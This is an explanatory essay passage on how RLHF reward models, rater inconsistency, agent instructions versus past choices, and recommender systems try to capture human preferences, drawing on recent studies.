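Nobody has built a system that extrapolates what humanity would want. Companies that train chatbots instead ask people to pick the better of two answers.

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts with a language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of writing how to continue a text. Such a program writes fluently but doesn't reliably do what people ask. Developers then take three steps:

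1. People known as raters or annotators read a request and two possible answers, and choose the answer they prefer.
2. The developers use these choices to train a second program, the reward model. It gives every answer a score, and training adjusts the scores until the answers that raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

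Raters never see most of what the language model writes in the third step. The reward model scores that text in their place, so whatever it has wrongly learned from their choices affects everything that follows.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that this procedure assumes that each rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining many raters' choices recovers the truth when the raters disagree. Researchers have debated the third assumption at length but have given less attention to the first two, which are much like the expression view.

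### Three ways to get a 75% vote

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a rater chooses A is

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The predicted probability that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores. If there is no gap, the probability is 50%. The higher-scored response has a 73% chance of being preferred if the gap is 1, and a 95% chance if the gap is 3. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

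Suppose 100 raters compare A and B, and 75 choose A. The formula fits this vote when exp(−(r_A − r_B)) = 1/3, so r_A − r_B is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. But at least three very different groups of raters could have voted this way.

In the first group, every rater leans slightly towards A and would choose it three times out of four, depending on what came to mind, much as the second traveller usually rejected the long wait. In the second group, 75 people firmly prefer A and 25 firmly prefer B. Nobody in the third group has a preference. Half of them always choose whichever answer comes first, which happened to be A every time, and the other half toss a coin.

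Asking everyone again would tell the groups apart, especially with the answers in the opposite order.

| | Raters who repeat their choice, same order | Raters who repeat their choice, order reversed | Vote for A, order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak shared preference | 62.5% | 62.5% | 75% |
| Divided group | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Guessing, with a habit | 75% | 25% | 25% |

Developers rarely have this information. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, the most widely used datasets seldom include two ratings of the same answer by the same person. The reward model therefore learns a gap of 1.1 in all three cases, and training pushes the chatbot towards A. That suits the first group. In the second, it gives a quarter of people an answer they firmly reject. In the third, it trains the chatbot on a preference that came only from where the answers appeared on the screen. Showing A first to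 only half of the raters would bring the third group's vote down to 50% and remove the false gap, but it wouldn't correct for raters' other habits, such as choosing the longer answer.

Divided groups cause a further problem when there are more than two answers. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that RLHF with many raters amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, in which an answer gets a point each time a voter ranks it above another. Suppose that, from best to worst, 60 raters rank three answers A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. A gets 120 points, B gets 140 and C gets 40. The reward model will score B highest, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. That may be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks B last, but few raters know that their rankings are counted as votes.

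### A greeting worth 10, 50 and 100

Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' responses into four kinds. Two are the non-attitudes and constructed preferences familiar from surveys and gambling experiments. The other two are measurement artifacts, which come from a faulty task or a rater who misreads it, and genuine preferences, which reflect what the rater values but may not be fully settled.

To tell them apart, they propose checking whether a rater gives the same response at a later date, when the wording changes, when the order changes, and to another question about the same value. They could run the first two checks on existing datasets.

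The first dataset, PRISM, contains conversations between AI models and crowdworkers from many countries, who scored the models' answers from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in which the same person had scored two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of these, or 20%, the two scores differed by at least 15 points. They examined 44 cases in which the request, the answer and the AI model were the same in both exchanges. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

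One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could be called balanced or evasive. A third gave 47 and then 1 to an answer that only repeated the question, presumably because he hadn't read it properly the first time.

The 44 cases were all ones in which the scores had moved by at least 15 points, so it doesn't follow that 57% of all ratings are non-attitudes. The researchers also based their classification partly on the content being rated. They counted a large change in the score for a greeting as a non-attitude because they could see no basis for a preference about it. A person's scores can also change while her comparisons stay the same. The rater whose score for a greeting changed might still have chosen it over an insult every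 time.

In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI system were, also from 0 to 100. Three pairs of requests had the same meaning in different words. People's two ratings for a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a request for a plan to raise its power while suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a constructed preference that followed the wording. But the rater may have been firmly against sabotaging reactors and not realised that the second request was dangerous. In that case, her preference was stable and she was mistaken about the facts.

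They also found that the more consistent half of raters, those who contradicted themselves less often, rated requests as 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half did. When the researchers removed the inconsistent raters, the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests. The inconsistent raters were also more lenient about harm, so their contradictions didn't cancel out as random slips mostly would. A developer who counts everyone equally therefore gets a more lenient chatbot.

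The 18.6% is good evidence that the verdicts depend on whose ratings count, but much weaker evidence about which verdicts are correct. Severe raters may look consistent however little thought they give the task, because someone who gives nearly every request 100 can hardly contradict herself. Some close verdicts would also flip if a developer removed the same number of raters at random. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or discounting inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model. A developer also could not easily avoid hiring inconsistent raters, because raters' age, politics, personality and other traits explained almost none of the inconsistency.

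They concede that many comparisons, particularly between a clearly better answer and a clearly worse one, probably rest on stable preferences. They also accept that choosing A in 75% of contexts can reflect a real but weak preference, which is reasonable to train on. But they worry that non-attitudes and reactions to wording can produce the same percentage.

Other researchers' checks support the concession. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days. Choices they had first marked as "slightly better" were too inconsistent to use in testing, so the researchers kept only the "much better" ones. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports that people's ratings of the similarity between two AI answers were highly stable when they later saw the same pair in reverse order. Similarity is presumably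 easier to judge than political neutrality or emotional support, but the result is evidence against the idea that raters generally answer at random.

### Raters who defended the wrong answer

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the card trick from the choice-blindness experiments on raters. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After some choices, the next page showed the chosen answer alone, and participants were asked why it was better. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected answer instead, under a heading that presented it as their choice.

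The participants reported only 18 of these 200 swaps, and 39 people reported none. One of them had chosen a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is known as the morning star. When instead shown a muddled answer that called Lucifer a planet, this person praised its "specific and accurate information". Some participants probably noticed a swap but didn't report it, as pupil measurements suggest happened in the older experiments. Nine who had reported nothing during the task described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards.

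However, the answers were swapped after participants had chosen, by which point an ordinary rating platform would have recorded the choice. The study therefore doesn't show that the original labels were wrong. Some of the explanations suggest that people had reasons for their original choices. In 34.5% of the swaps, the explanation fitted the answer the person had chosen, even though the other one was on the screen. In 21% it fitted the swapped answer, and in 35.5% it was too vague to tell. AI models did most of this sorting, though Wu checked it by hand.

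The study gives a better reason to distrust the explanations raters write afterwards, and to doubt that raters would notice if software recorded their choices wrongly. Wu mentions one such fault, a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

The pairs in Wu's study came from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when chance would have given about 50%. This suggests that many labels would have been different if someone else had labeled the pairs. It doesn't show that the participants or the original labelers were guessing, because two people can disagree while each has a firm preference.

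Wu also tested how much harm wrong labels would do. The 75% vote shows what to expect. If a random fraction s of the labels gets reversed, the share of votes for A becomes

0.75(1 − s) + 0.25s

If 10% of labels are reversed, the share favoring A falls to 70% and the score gap shrinks from 1.1 to 0.85. If 30% are reversed, the share is 60% and the gap is 0.41. A scores higher until half of the labels are wrong, so a test that checks only which answer scores higher would hardly detect the reduction in the gap.

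Wu found much the same when training two reward models on about 160,000 pairs, with different fractions of the labels reversed. In the smaller model, reversing 30% of the labels lowered accuracy on new pairs by only 4.5 percentage points, but reversing 16% halved the average gap between its scores for the two answers in a pair. Halving the gap in the larger model took 33%. When half of the labels were reversed, the smaller model's scores tended to rise with the length of the answer, so they still weren't random.

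Wu then had the corrupted models pick the best of up to 64 answers to the same request. When half of the labels were reversed, a reward model trained on the original labels rated the corrupted models' picks no better than random ones. But the more answers a corrupted model could choose from, the higher it scored its own pick, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the system was improving.

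Reversing the 30% of labels with the smallest score gaps erased nearly all of what the reward models had learned, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps did far less damage. This result is more relevant to a bias that pushes most close calls the same way, such as a preference for longer answers, than to undecided raters. People are least sure of close calls, but a rater who guesses is right about half the time, whereas Wu reversed every label in that group.

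### Half of the raters want the truth

Raters can have firm preferences, report them accurately and still mislead the developer if they use the same word for different things. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) studied what 1,500 people in the PRISM project wrote when asked how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%.

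Most people who asked for truthfulness just wrote words like "factual" or "accurate", but those who said more disagreed about what it involves. Some wanted the system to present all sides and let them decide. Others wanted reliable sources or expert consensus. A smaller group mentioned scientific methods such as peer review, and some wanted unpopular or politically incorrect facts. Many asked the system to admit when it wasn't sure. *PRISM-X* (2026) likewise sorts people's wishes for honesty, factual truth, admissions of uncertainty and multiple viewpoints into separate groups.

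Suppose three raters compare two answers about whether a vaccine is safe. One answer reports the medical consensus with references, and the other gives equal space to critics. A rater who associates truth with experts picks the first, and one who wants to hear every side picks the second. The third wants the system to admit doubt and picks whichever answer does so more clearly. Each could make the same choice every time. The raters disagree about what makes an answer true, but the reward model would be trained only on their choices about which answer is better.

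People also attached conditions to their wishes. One wanted the system never to sound human "unless otherwise asked". A rater comparing two answers can't say what the system should do by default and what it should do on request. The survey question invited people to describe how the system should behave in different contexts, so it may have prompted some of these conditions.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat the answers as first thoughts, not considered views. People wrote about 40 words on average, in a survey of some 20 questions that typically took 13 minutes. The two people who sorted a sample of the answers agreed only moderately (0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The percentages are therefore rough, but the quotations leave little doubt that people mean different things by truth.

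Whole datasets can conflict in a similar way. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2026) analysed seven datasets to see which features of an answer predicted that people would choose it. In HH-RLHF, raters tended to reject answers that went along with violent or illegal requests. On LMArena, a website where visitors vote between chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. A developer who combines the two datasets is training the reward model on contradictory data about refusals. A comparison also can't reveal how much a rater cares about a quality that both answers share, such as politeness.

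### Which path do you prefer?

People with the same values can choose differently when the question changes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* with a simple computer game in which a vehicle drives around a grid. The vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for every coin, and gains 50 for reaching its destination. The researchers taught participants these rules before showing them pairs of short paths.

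Three groups of nine people answered different questions about the same pairs:

- "Which path do you prefer?"
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

A researcher might ask someone which of two paths in a game they prefer. On one, the player collects a coin but moves away from the destination. On the other, the player collects nothing but heads straight for it. The first path has the better immediate outcome, while the second reflects the better decision. Even someone who knows exactly how the game works has to guess which of these the researcher means by "prefer".

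Asking about immediate outcomes made people slightly more likely to choose the path that had earned more points so far. Asking about decision-making moved their choices slightly in the intended direction, but too little to rule out chance. In a harder version of the game, with tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places, the researchers asked ten people "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to draw attention to where the vehicle ended up. The question instead moved people significantly towards judging the quality of the decisions.

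The effects and the groups were small. Most chatbot training also compares single answers, for which these ways of judging differ less than for a series of moves. But everyone in the experiment knew the same scoring rules, so differences of opinion about what is good can hardly explain the results. The researchers give the example of a lottery, where winning is better than losing but buying a ticket is usually a bad decision. A person can believe both, and when asked which she "prefers", she has to choose which belief to report.

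Teaching people to calculate one of these quantities before they compared paths had a much stronger effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend designing questions and training to make raters' choices fit the developer's formula without changing their underlying values. The researchers could check this in the game because they had set the values themselves. This is harder to check when a rater compares two replies to someone whose marriage is failing, and the training might then give the rater the view that the developer hoped to measure.

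### What each remedy leaves untouched

The simplest remedy is to ask some questions twice. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), which asks people what a robot should do in everyday situations, repeats 20 of its 1,800 scenarios and gives more weight to people who answer them consistently. This adds little work, but 20 repeats give only a rough measure of a person's reliability. Someone who would repeat her answer 80% of the time could easily score 70% or 90% on 20 yes-or-no questions. Finding out which questions people answer unreliably takes many more repeats, and checking every rating would double the work. People may also remember their earlier answers, which makes them look more consistent than they are.

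A less obvious problem with weighting people by consistency is that it discounts weak but real preferences. In the group with a weak shared preference for A, raters repeat their choices only 62.5% of the time, so the method would treat them as careless. It would give full weight to someone who always picks the longer answer, or who has always taken "helpful" to mean "comforting". Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency tests can't detect such differences in meaning, and suggest interviewing raters about how they understand the question.

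Developers can also let raters say that they have no preference. This yields fewer usable choices for the same money, and tired raters may choose this option to finish sooner. The option also helps only when raters realise they have no preference, and the experiments with gambles suggest that many people don't.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues count "no preference" as half a vote for each option, which pulls the reward model's scores for the two together. That is right for someone who is indifferent but wrong for Hanna, who couldn't rank a legal career against a musical one, because with equal scores a small bonus would be enough to put law ahead. The researchers left out pairs that people marked "can't tell", which avoids recording a false tie. But a reward model scores every answer it receives, so it will still rank such pairs from what it learned on other pairs.

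A third approach is to model disagreement instead of averaging everyone's choices together. Movva and colleagues learned separate weights for individual raters in a dataset called Community Alignment, so the same feature could count in an answer's favor for one person and against it for another. With a few examples from each person, this improved predictions of that person's other choices. Separate weights would serve the divided group much better than a single score gap of 1.1, since the chatbot could give A to most people and B to the rest.

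The developer needs several answers from each person and must know who is using the system. Someone must also decide which preferences the system should follow, because some LMArena visitors vote for toxic answers. Movva and colleagues suggest personalising only certain features, such as whether an answer uses paragraphs or bullet points. Non-attitudes remain a problem, because a model with separate weights for each rater may treat someone's habit of picking the first answer as a personal taste. Correcting for such habits still wouldn't reveal a preference that the person doesn't have.

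Even when developers know how people disagree, they still have to decide what a chatbot should tell everyone. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes between treating raters' judgments as an extension of the developer's own, as evidence, and as having authority. If raters provide evidence about whether a bridge design is safe, it makes sense to ask who knows most about bridges. But an expert's vote shouldn't automatically count for more when raters have the authority to decide how a public service should treat them.

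Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that raters mostly judge how good an answer is rather than report their personal preferences, much as a driving examiner can assess a left turn without wanting to go left. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which describes the Community Alignment dataset, offers some support. It notes that "preference" data often come from people applying someone else's criteria, whereas the dataset's 3,603 raters were told to follow their own opinions.

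On this view, developers should train each system to meet the standards that suit its role, instead of treating preferences as the target. A good general assistant would learn what its user wants without assuming that she is certain about it. It would give Hanna the information she needs without claiming to know which career is better, and it would refuse to harm other people on her behalf.

This approach deals fairly well with missing preferences. People can see that "Hi there!" is an adequate reply to "Hello" without having strong feelings about it. The approach also gives developers a reason not to count every vote equally. If most raters fail to notice that a phrase insults a minority, a standard against demeaning people can justify giving more weight to the votes of the people it insults. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still accept single scores for narrow tasks such as travel planning, where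 people often know how to weigh time against comfort. But the second traveller had no idea what fourteen hours in an airport was worth to her, which is a reason to be more cautious even about travel planning.

The main drawback is that somebody has to choose the standards and defend them to people who disagree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society will have to decide collectively what a good assistant is. They also expect developers to teach systems these standards through human judgments. This brings back many of the earlier difficulties, because raters can misread a standard, apply it differently when the wording changes, or disagree about what it means to be truthful. The PluriHarms raters were judging harm rather than stating their own preferences, and one of them still rated one request to tamper with a reactor 100 and the other 0.

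## Instructions and past choices as guides for an AI agent

Millions of people may use a chatbot trained on raters' choices, but an agent that books flights or invests savings has to follow one person's wishes. It can learn about her preferences from what she writes, what she has chosen before, or both, but these sources often conflict.

### Thirteen lotteries and a prompt

Ellis and Huang compared written instructions with past choices in an experiment with 267 people. Participants first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, such as $3 for certain or an 80% chance of $4. They then wrote a prompt instructing an AI agent how to choose lotteries for them. They had to spend at least a minute on it and could look back at their choices as they wrote. Afterwards they chose from 13 new pairs similar to the first set.

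For each participant, the researchers set up two agents, one given only her 13 earlier choices and the other only the prompt she had written. Both agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and predicted what she would choose in the new pairs. Participants had reason to write their prompts carefully, because either agent's decisions could determine their bonus. They didn't know that the researchers would compare the agents' predictions with their later choices, so they had no reason to make those choices match their prompts.

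| What the AI model received | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that an AI wrote from her choices | 73% |
| Her 13 earlier choices | 74% |

Compared with knowing nothing about the person, using people's own prompts raised the accuracy of predictions by six percentage points, and using their past choices raised it by nine. The difference amounts to about four more correct predictions in every 130. Two past choices were enough to match the prompts.

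### Why people's prompts did worse

People might have written poor prompts, or the agent might have misread good ones. To find out which, Ellis and Huang gave Claude each person's 13 choices and the same instructions she had received, and had it write a prompt for her. These prompts did about as well as the choices, so the agent could use a written description if it was good enough.

In an earlier version of the paper, dated April 2026 and based on 147 participants, people's own prompts predicted only 69% of the choices they had just made and could still see on the screen. The prompts did about as well on their later choices (71%), so a change of taste between the two sets can't explain the errors. In that version, Claude's prompts also worked when OpenAI's GPT-5.4 made the predictions, but the prompts GPT-5.4 wrote were no better than people's own.

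These results support the expression view's assumption that preferences can be put into words. Nearly everything that made the choices predictable could be written down in ordinary English. The results offer less support for the assumption that people know their preferences, because Claude worked out its descriptions from the choices, as a stranger could have done. Participants might have recognised themselves in the descriptions or been surprised by them.

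Some people's choices were harder to describe than others. Suppose a woman chooses a certain $3 over an 80% chance of $4, but chooses a 20% chance of $4 over a 25% chance of $3. The second pair offers the same prizes with both chances divided by four, so under expected-utility theory she should choose the same prize both times. If she writes "I prefer the safer option", she describes only her first choice correctly.

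In the earlier version, people who had no violations of this kind wrote prompts that worked about as well as their choices. Each additional violation lowered the agent's accuracy by 4.4 percentage points when it had the prompt and by 2.2 points when it had the choices.

The experiment counts a prediction as correct only if it matches what the person later chose. This may underrate some of the prompts. A participant who looked back at her answers could have noticed that they conflicted, as Savage did with his, and written down the rule she wished she had followed. If she then went back to choosing as she had before, the experiment would have marked an agent wrong for following her rule.

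### The quarter that no agent predicted

Even when given people's past choices, the agents got about a quarter of the new choices wrong. People may have had firm preferences that the agents failed to learn, or their choices may have been too inconsistent for anyone to predict. Ellis and Huang didn't measure inconsistency directly, because no pair in the second set exactly repeated one from the first.

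Much of the difficulty in predicting these choices may come from people's own inconsistency. Four of the hard pairs in the first set came from the experiment by Agranov and Ortoleva, in which many students changed their answers when the same question came up again. If someone always gives the same answer to six questions and tosses a coin on the other seven, even a perfect predictor would average only 73%. In the earlier version, the researchers' fitted model of risk-taking gave one option a probability above 75% for a typical participant on only eight of the 13 questions. However, this may be because the model was fitted to only 13 choices.

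Asking every question twice would help to settle this. Suppose a person chooses her favoured lottery with probability f each time. She will then give the same answer twice with probability

f² + (1 − f)²

and no agent can predict her answer more than a fraction f of the time. If people repeated only 62.5% of their answers, the most an agent could predict would be 75%, and the agents in this experiment would have learned nearly everything there was to learn. If people repeated 95%, an agent could in principle reach 97%, and a great deal about their preferences would still be missing.

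### Which agent people trusted

Before seeing the new lotteries, participants decided whether to give their past choices or their prompt to an agent that might determine their bonus. Only 56% picked the one that worked better for them, which is not reliably above chance.

In the earlier version, people who sent their prompt expected it to beat their choices by about seven percentage points, but the choices beat it by about four. When participants explained their decision, 77% mentioned how capable the AI was and only half mentioned how well they could communicate. However, with 13 questions, which of two similar agents scores higher often depends on luck, so even someone who judged her own prompt correctly would sometimes have picked the agent that scored lower.

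Giving the model both the prompt and the past choices wasn't a safe solution either. In the earlier version, Claude correctly predicted 72% of choices with both sources and 75% with the past choices alone. The two sources pointed to different lotteries in a quarter of cases, and Claude then followed the prompt about two thirds of the time, although the past choices were the better guide. GPT-5.4 followed each source in about half of such cases and did about as well with both as with the past choices alone.

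### When everyone has the same goal

In the lottery experiment, people differed both in what they wanted and in how well they described it. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra gave everyone the same goal, to make as much money as possible from the sale of a used Toyota. Each participant wrote one set of instructions for an AI buyer and another for an AI seller, which negotiated with other participants' agents. Participants could test their instructions in simulated negotiations as often as they liked. Without a deal, the seller would get $18,000 for the car as a trade-in and the buyer would pay a dealer $22,000, so the agents were bargaining over $4,000.

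The agents' results varied at least as much as those of people who negotiated in person. According to Grigory Bronevetsky's 2026 notes on a talk by Imas, people who did their own bargaining most often split the money equally. The participants' personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation in the agents' results, though the agents had no access to this information. Differences in the text of the prompts explained 63%.

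Imas and colleagues compare a prompt to a contract, which can't cover everything that might happen. They call the ability to get an agent to pursue one's goal "machine fluency", and they expect differences in it to become a new source of inequality.

These participants knew their aim and could have stated it in one sentence. Many still got poor results, because stating the aim didn't tell the agent how to bargain. According to Bronevetsky's notes, bad prompts only set strict limits, such as a maximum price, while good ones explain a strategy and an overall goal. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people can't say what they want, but better evidence that saying it isn't enough, since a person also has to foresee what the agent will do with her words.

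### A bowl of potato chips

Websites that recommend posts and videos have relied for years on people's past choices, which seem to avoid the difficulty of writing instructions. But a record of what people did includes things they wish they hadn't done. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan give the example in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips before she knows it. Her host might conclude that she loves them and refill the bowl, when she hopes he will take it away. If she had finished a bowl of salad, he could refill it without much worry.

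Kleinberg and colleagues turn this into a model of someone with an impulsive side and a thoughtful side who looks at a series of posts or videos. Each item has a probability p of appealing to her impulsive side, in which case she goes on to the next one automatically. Otherwise her thoughtful side decides whether to stay. After each item, there is a probability q that her thoughtful side still wants more. As long as it does, an item is worth v to her on average, and once it doesn't, further items are worth nothing. Each item also takes time she could have spent on something else, and the value of that time can be set at 1.

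If the visit is worthwhile overall, these assumptions imply that the average number of items she looks at is

L = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The first term is how many items she wants, and the second is how many more she looks at after she would rather have stopped. The net value of the visit to her thoughtful side is

U = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 1.5 and a company changes its videos in one of two ways.

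| | Videos she wants | Further videos | Total | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original videos (q = 0.9, p = 0.5) | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| More tempting videos (q = 0.9, p = 0.8) | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| More satisfying videos (q = 0.923, p = 0.5) | 13 | 1 | 14 | 5.5 |

Both changes raise the total from 11 to 14. A company that measures only how much she watches would rate them equally, although one makes her better off and the other worse off. If the company made the videos even more tempting, with p at 0.9, a visit would last 19 videos and have a net value of −4. Her thoughtful side would foresee this and stop her from opening the app at all. This could explain why some of a website's heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

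The company in the model makes this mistake even though it only wants to make its users happy. The model assumes that the thoughtful side's preferences are the real ones, but a woman who regrets an evening of videos might have needed the rest. A company can see that viewing time is ambiguous without settling which preferences are real. It needs other evidence, for the same reason that nobody could infer a person's rewards from her behaviour alone.

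### What Twitter's users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, obtained such evidence by asking people about individual posts. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users of Twitter (now X). For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm chose tweets by predicting what the user would do, such as reply, share or linger. The users saw the two sets mixed together and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it.

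Twitter users liked the algorithm's selection very slightly better overall than the most recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the most recent ones by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's political tweets were much angrier, and its selection as a whole contained more hostility towards the other side. Yet tests inside Twitter had found that people spent more time on the site when the algorithm chose what they saw.

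Milli and colleagues then ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by what she had said she wanted. The top ten were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's selection, but almost entirely because they included fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People's considered answers evidently reflected some bias, and a website that followed them might show its users even more of what they already believed. However, the researchers had only about 20 tweets per person, half of them picked by the algorithm, and a larger pool might have contained civil tweets from opponents that people would have welcomed.

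The study gives limited support to the claim that behaviour is a misleading guide to what people want. For most tweets, what people engaged with was at least as good a guide to what they said they wanted as chronological order was. The two clearly conflicted over political tweets, where someone can be unable to ignore an infuriating tweet and still sincerely wish she hadn't seen it.

### Recommending what people would like to want

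In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when an algorithm bases its recommendations on what people would like to want. They first had 898 people look at 52 posts about news articles and say which articles they would read now or save for later. The participants also rated how much they "actually" wanted to read each article and how much they would "ideally" want to. The researchers used these answers to train algorithms to predict both ratings for a new person from her responses to 42 posts.

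In the main experiment, 6,488 new people responded to the 42 posts, and each received one recommendation from the remaining ten articles. Some got the article the algorithm predicted they would actually most want to read, and others got the one it predicted they would ideally most want to read. A third group got a random article. Recommendations based on ideal preferences were more likely to be personal finance tips, for instance, and less likely to be a story about a paternity scandal. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two kinds of recommendation differed.

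| | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (1 to 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (1 to 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (1 to 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (1 to 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People who got the ideal recommendations would also pay about 19% more for the service. Everyone had to read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen to, so the lower rows don't reflect only the keenest readers.

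The results fit the distinction between what people feel drawn to and what they are glad to have done, though here people also enjoyed what they felt drawn to. Khambatta and colleagues conclude that ideal recommendations leave users better off, but they measured only how people felt after one article. Someone who thinks she ought to read about personal finance may also think she ought to say it helped her. Following people for several months could show whether they saved more money or kept using the service.

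Both algorithms learned from what people said, since even the "actual" preferences were ratings. Both then based their recommendations on how new people responded to posts. The experiment shows that the same behaviour can lead to quite different recommendations, depending on what the developers asked an earlier group. A company could question a few hundred users in detail and use their answers to interpret what millions of others click on.

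### When to rely on words and when on choices

Past choices are the better guide when a person has made many similar decisions, paid attention to them and soon learned how they turned out. Someone who flies every month may have no idea what an hour of her time is worth in dollars, but an agent could estimate it from her last 30 tickets. It would have to leave out tickets her employer paid for and those she bought when she was much poorer. Choices can also reveal details that people don't think to mention. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), a study of news recommendations, reports that for 77% of 698 users, the category they clicked on most was among those they had said they preferred. But their stated preferences missed much of the variety in what they read.

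Words are a better guide than past choices when something has changed. An agent could not learn from a traveller's past flights that his sister is getting married on Saturday or that he has broken his leg. People also need words to rule out things they have never been offered and to ask for help breaking a habit. If a man who gambles every Friday tells his agent not to place any more bets, his history of gambling is a reason to take the instruction seriously, not to override it.

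An agent can treat explicit limits as binding and use past choices to fill in what the instructions leave open. "Spend no more than $1,000" should hold even for someone who usually spends $1,200, because the agent can't tell whether she has forgotten her habits or is trying to change them. Ellis and Huang point out that deferring to stated preferences may be attractive for safety, although it made Claude's predictions worse. When an instruction is vague, such as "I like to play it safe", the agent has more reason to check the person's past choices.

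Developers can also make better use of behaviour by observing people over longer periods and comparing new users with experienced ones, as *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) suggests. A traveller who books a long connection once may not have known what it would be like, but if she books another after sitting through the first, she has probably decided that the saving is worth the wait.

Instructions and past choices are not much help with the second traveller, who has no view on a fourteen-hour wait and has never had one. An agent can still extrapolate from her shorter layovers and buy a ticket, but it would be making the trade-off for her.

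## AI assistants that help people form their wishes

An assistant could help the second traveller work out how much a fourteen-hour wait matters to her, instead of making the trade-off for her. People often turn to chatbots before they have settled on an aim. *DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) describes a user who asks a chatbot for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The chatbot writes one in a neutral, formal tone. After a few lines she feels it isn't right but can't say why, so she asks for "a unique tone".

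An assistant that simply obeys the essay writer will pick an unusual tone for her and rewrite the essay in it. If it guesses wrong, she has another whole essay to read and still doesn't know what to ask for. A more careful assistant will ask what tone she has in mind. A question like that would have saved the first traveller from his long layover, because he knew the answer and had only left it out. But the essay writer doesn't know the answer, so whether she admits this or makes something up, she gets no closer to an essay she likes.

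Another assistant might show her three short openings: a confession, something dry and funny, and a plain report that leaves out feelings. She finds the confession too much and the report too distant, and realises that she wants to reveal something personal in a restrained way. Like the diner with a menu, she can notice how she reacts to each sample without first having to describe what she wants. A question can also give her something to react to if it contains a possible answer, such as "Should it be personal but restrained?"

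### A simulated user with a hidden aim

Kim and colleagues wanted to train language models to help people form their wishes. Training requires a score for every reply, but nobody can see how far a real person's aim has developed. They therefore built a simulated user, run by a language model, and gave it a hidden aim arranged as a tree, with general wishes at the top and specific ones branching off below. For example, "includes an animal" leads to "includes a pet", which leads to "includes a cat" and "set indoors".

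The simulated user starts with only the general wishes and can ask only for what it has discovered. If it has discovered only that it wants a pet, it can say that a dog isn't quite right, but it can't ask for a cat. The assistant's reply uncovers the next wish by asking about it directly or by showing something that fits it. Each near miss adds 0.25 to a running total. Once the total passes a randomly chosen threshold, the user becomes vaguely aware of the wish, or fully aware if it was already vaguely aware.

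The reward for a reply is the number of wishes it uncovers, minus a penalty for length. If Iₜ is the set of wishes the user has discovered by turn t, then

reward = |Iₜ₊₁| − |Iₜ| − penalty

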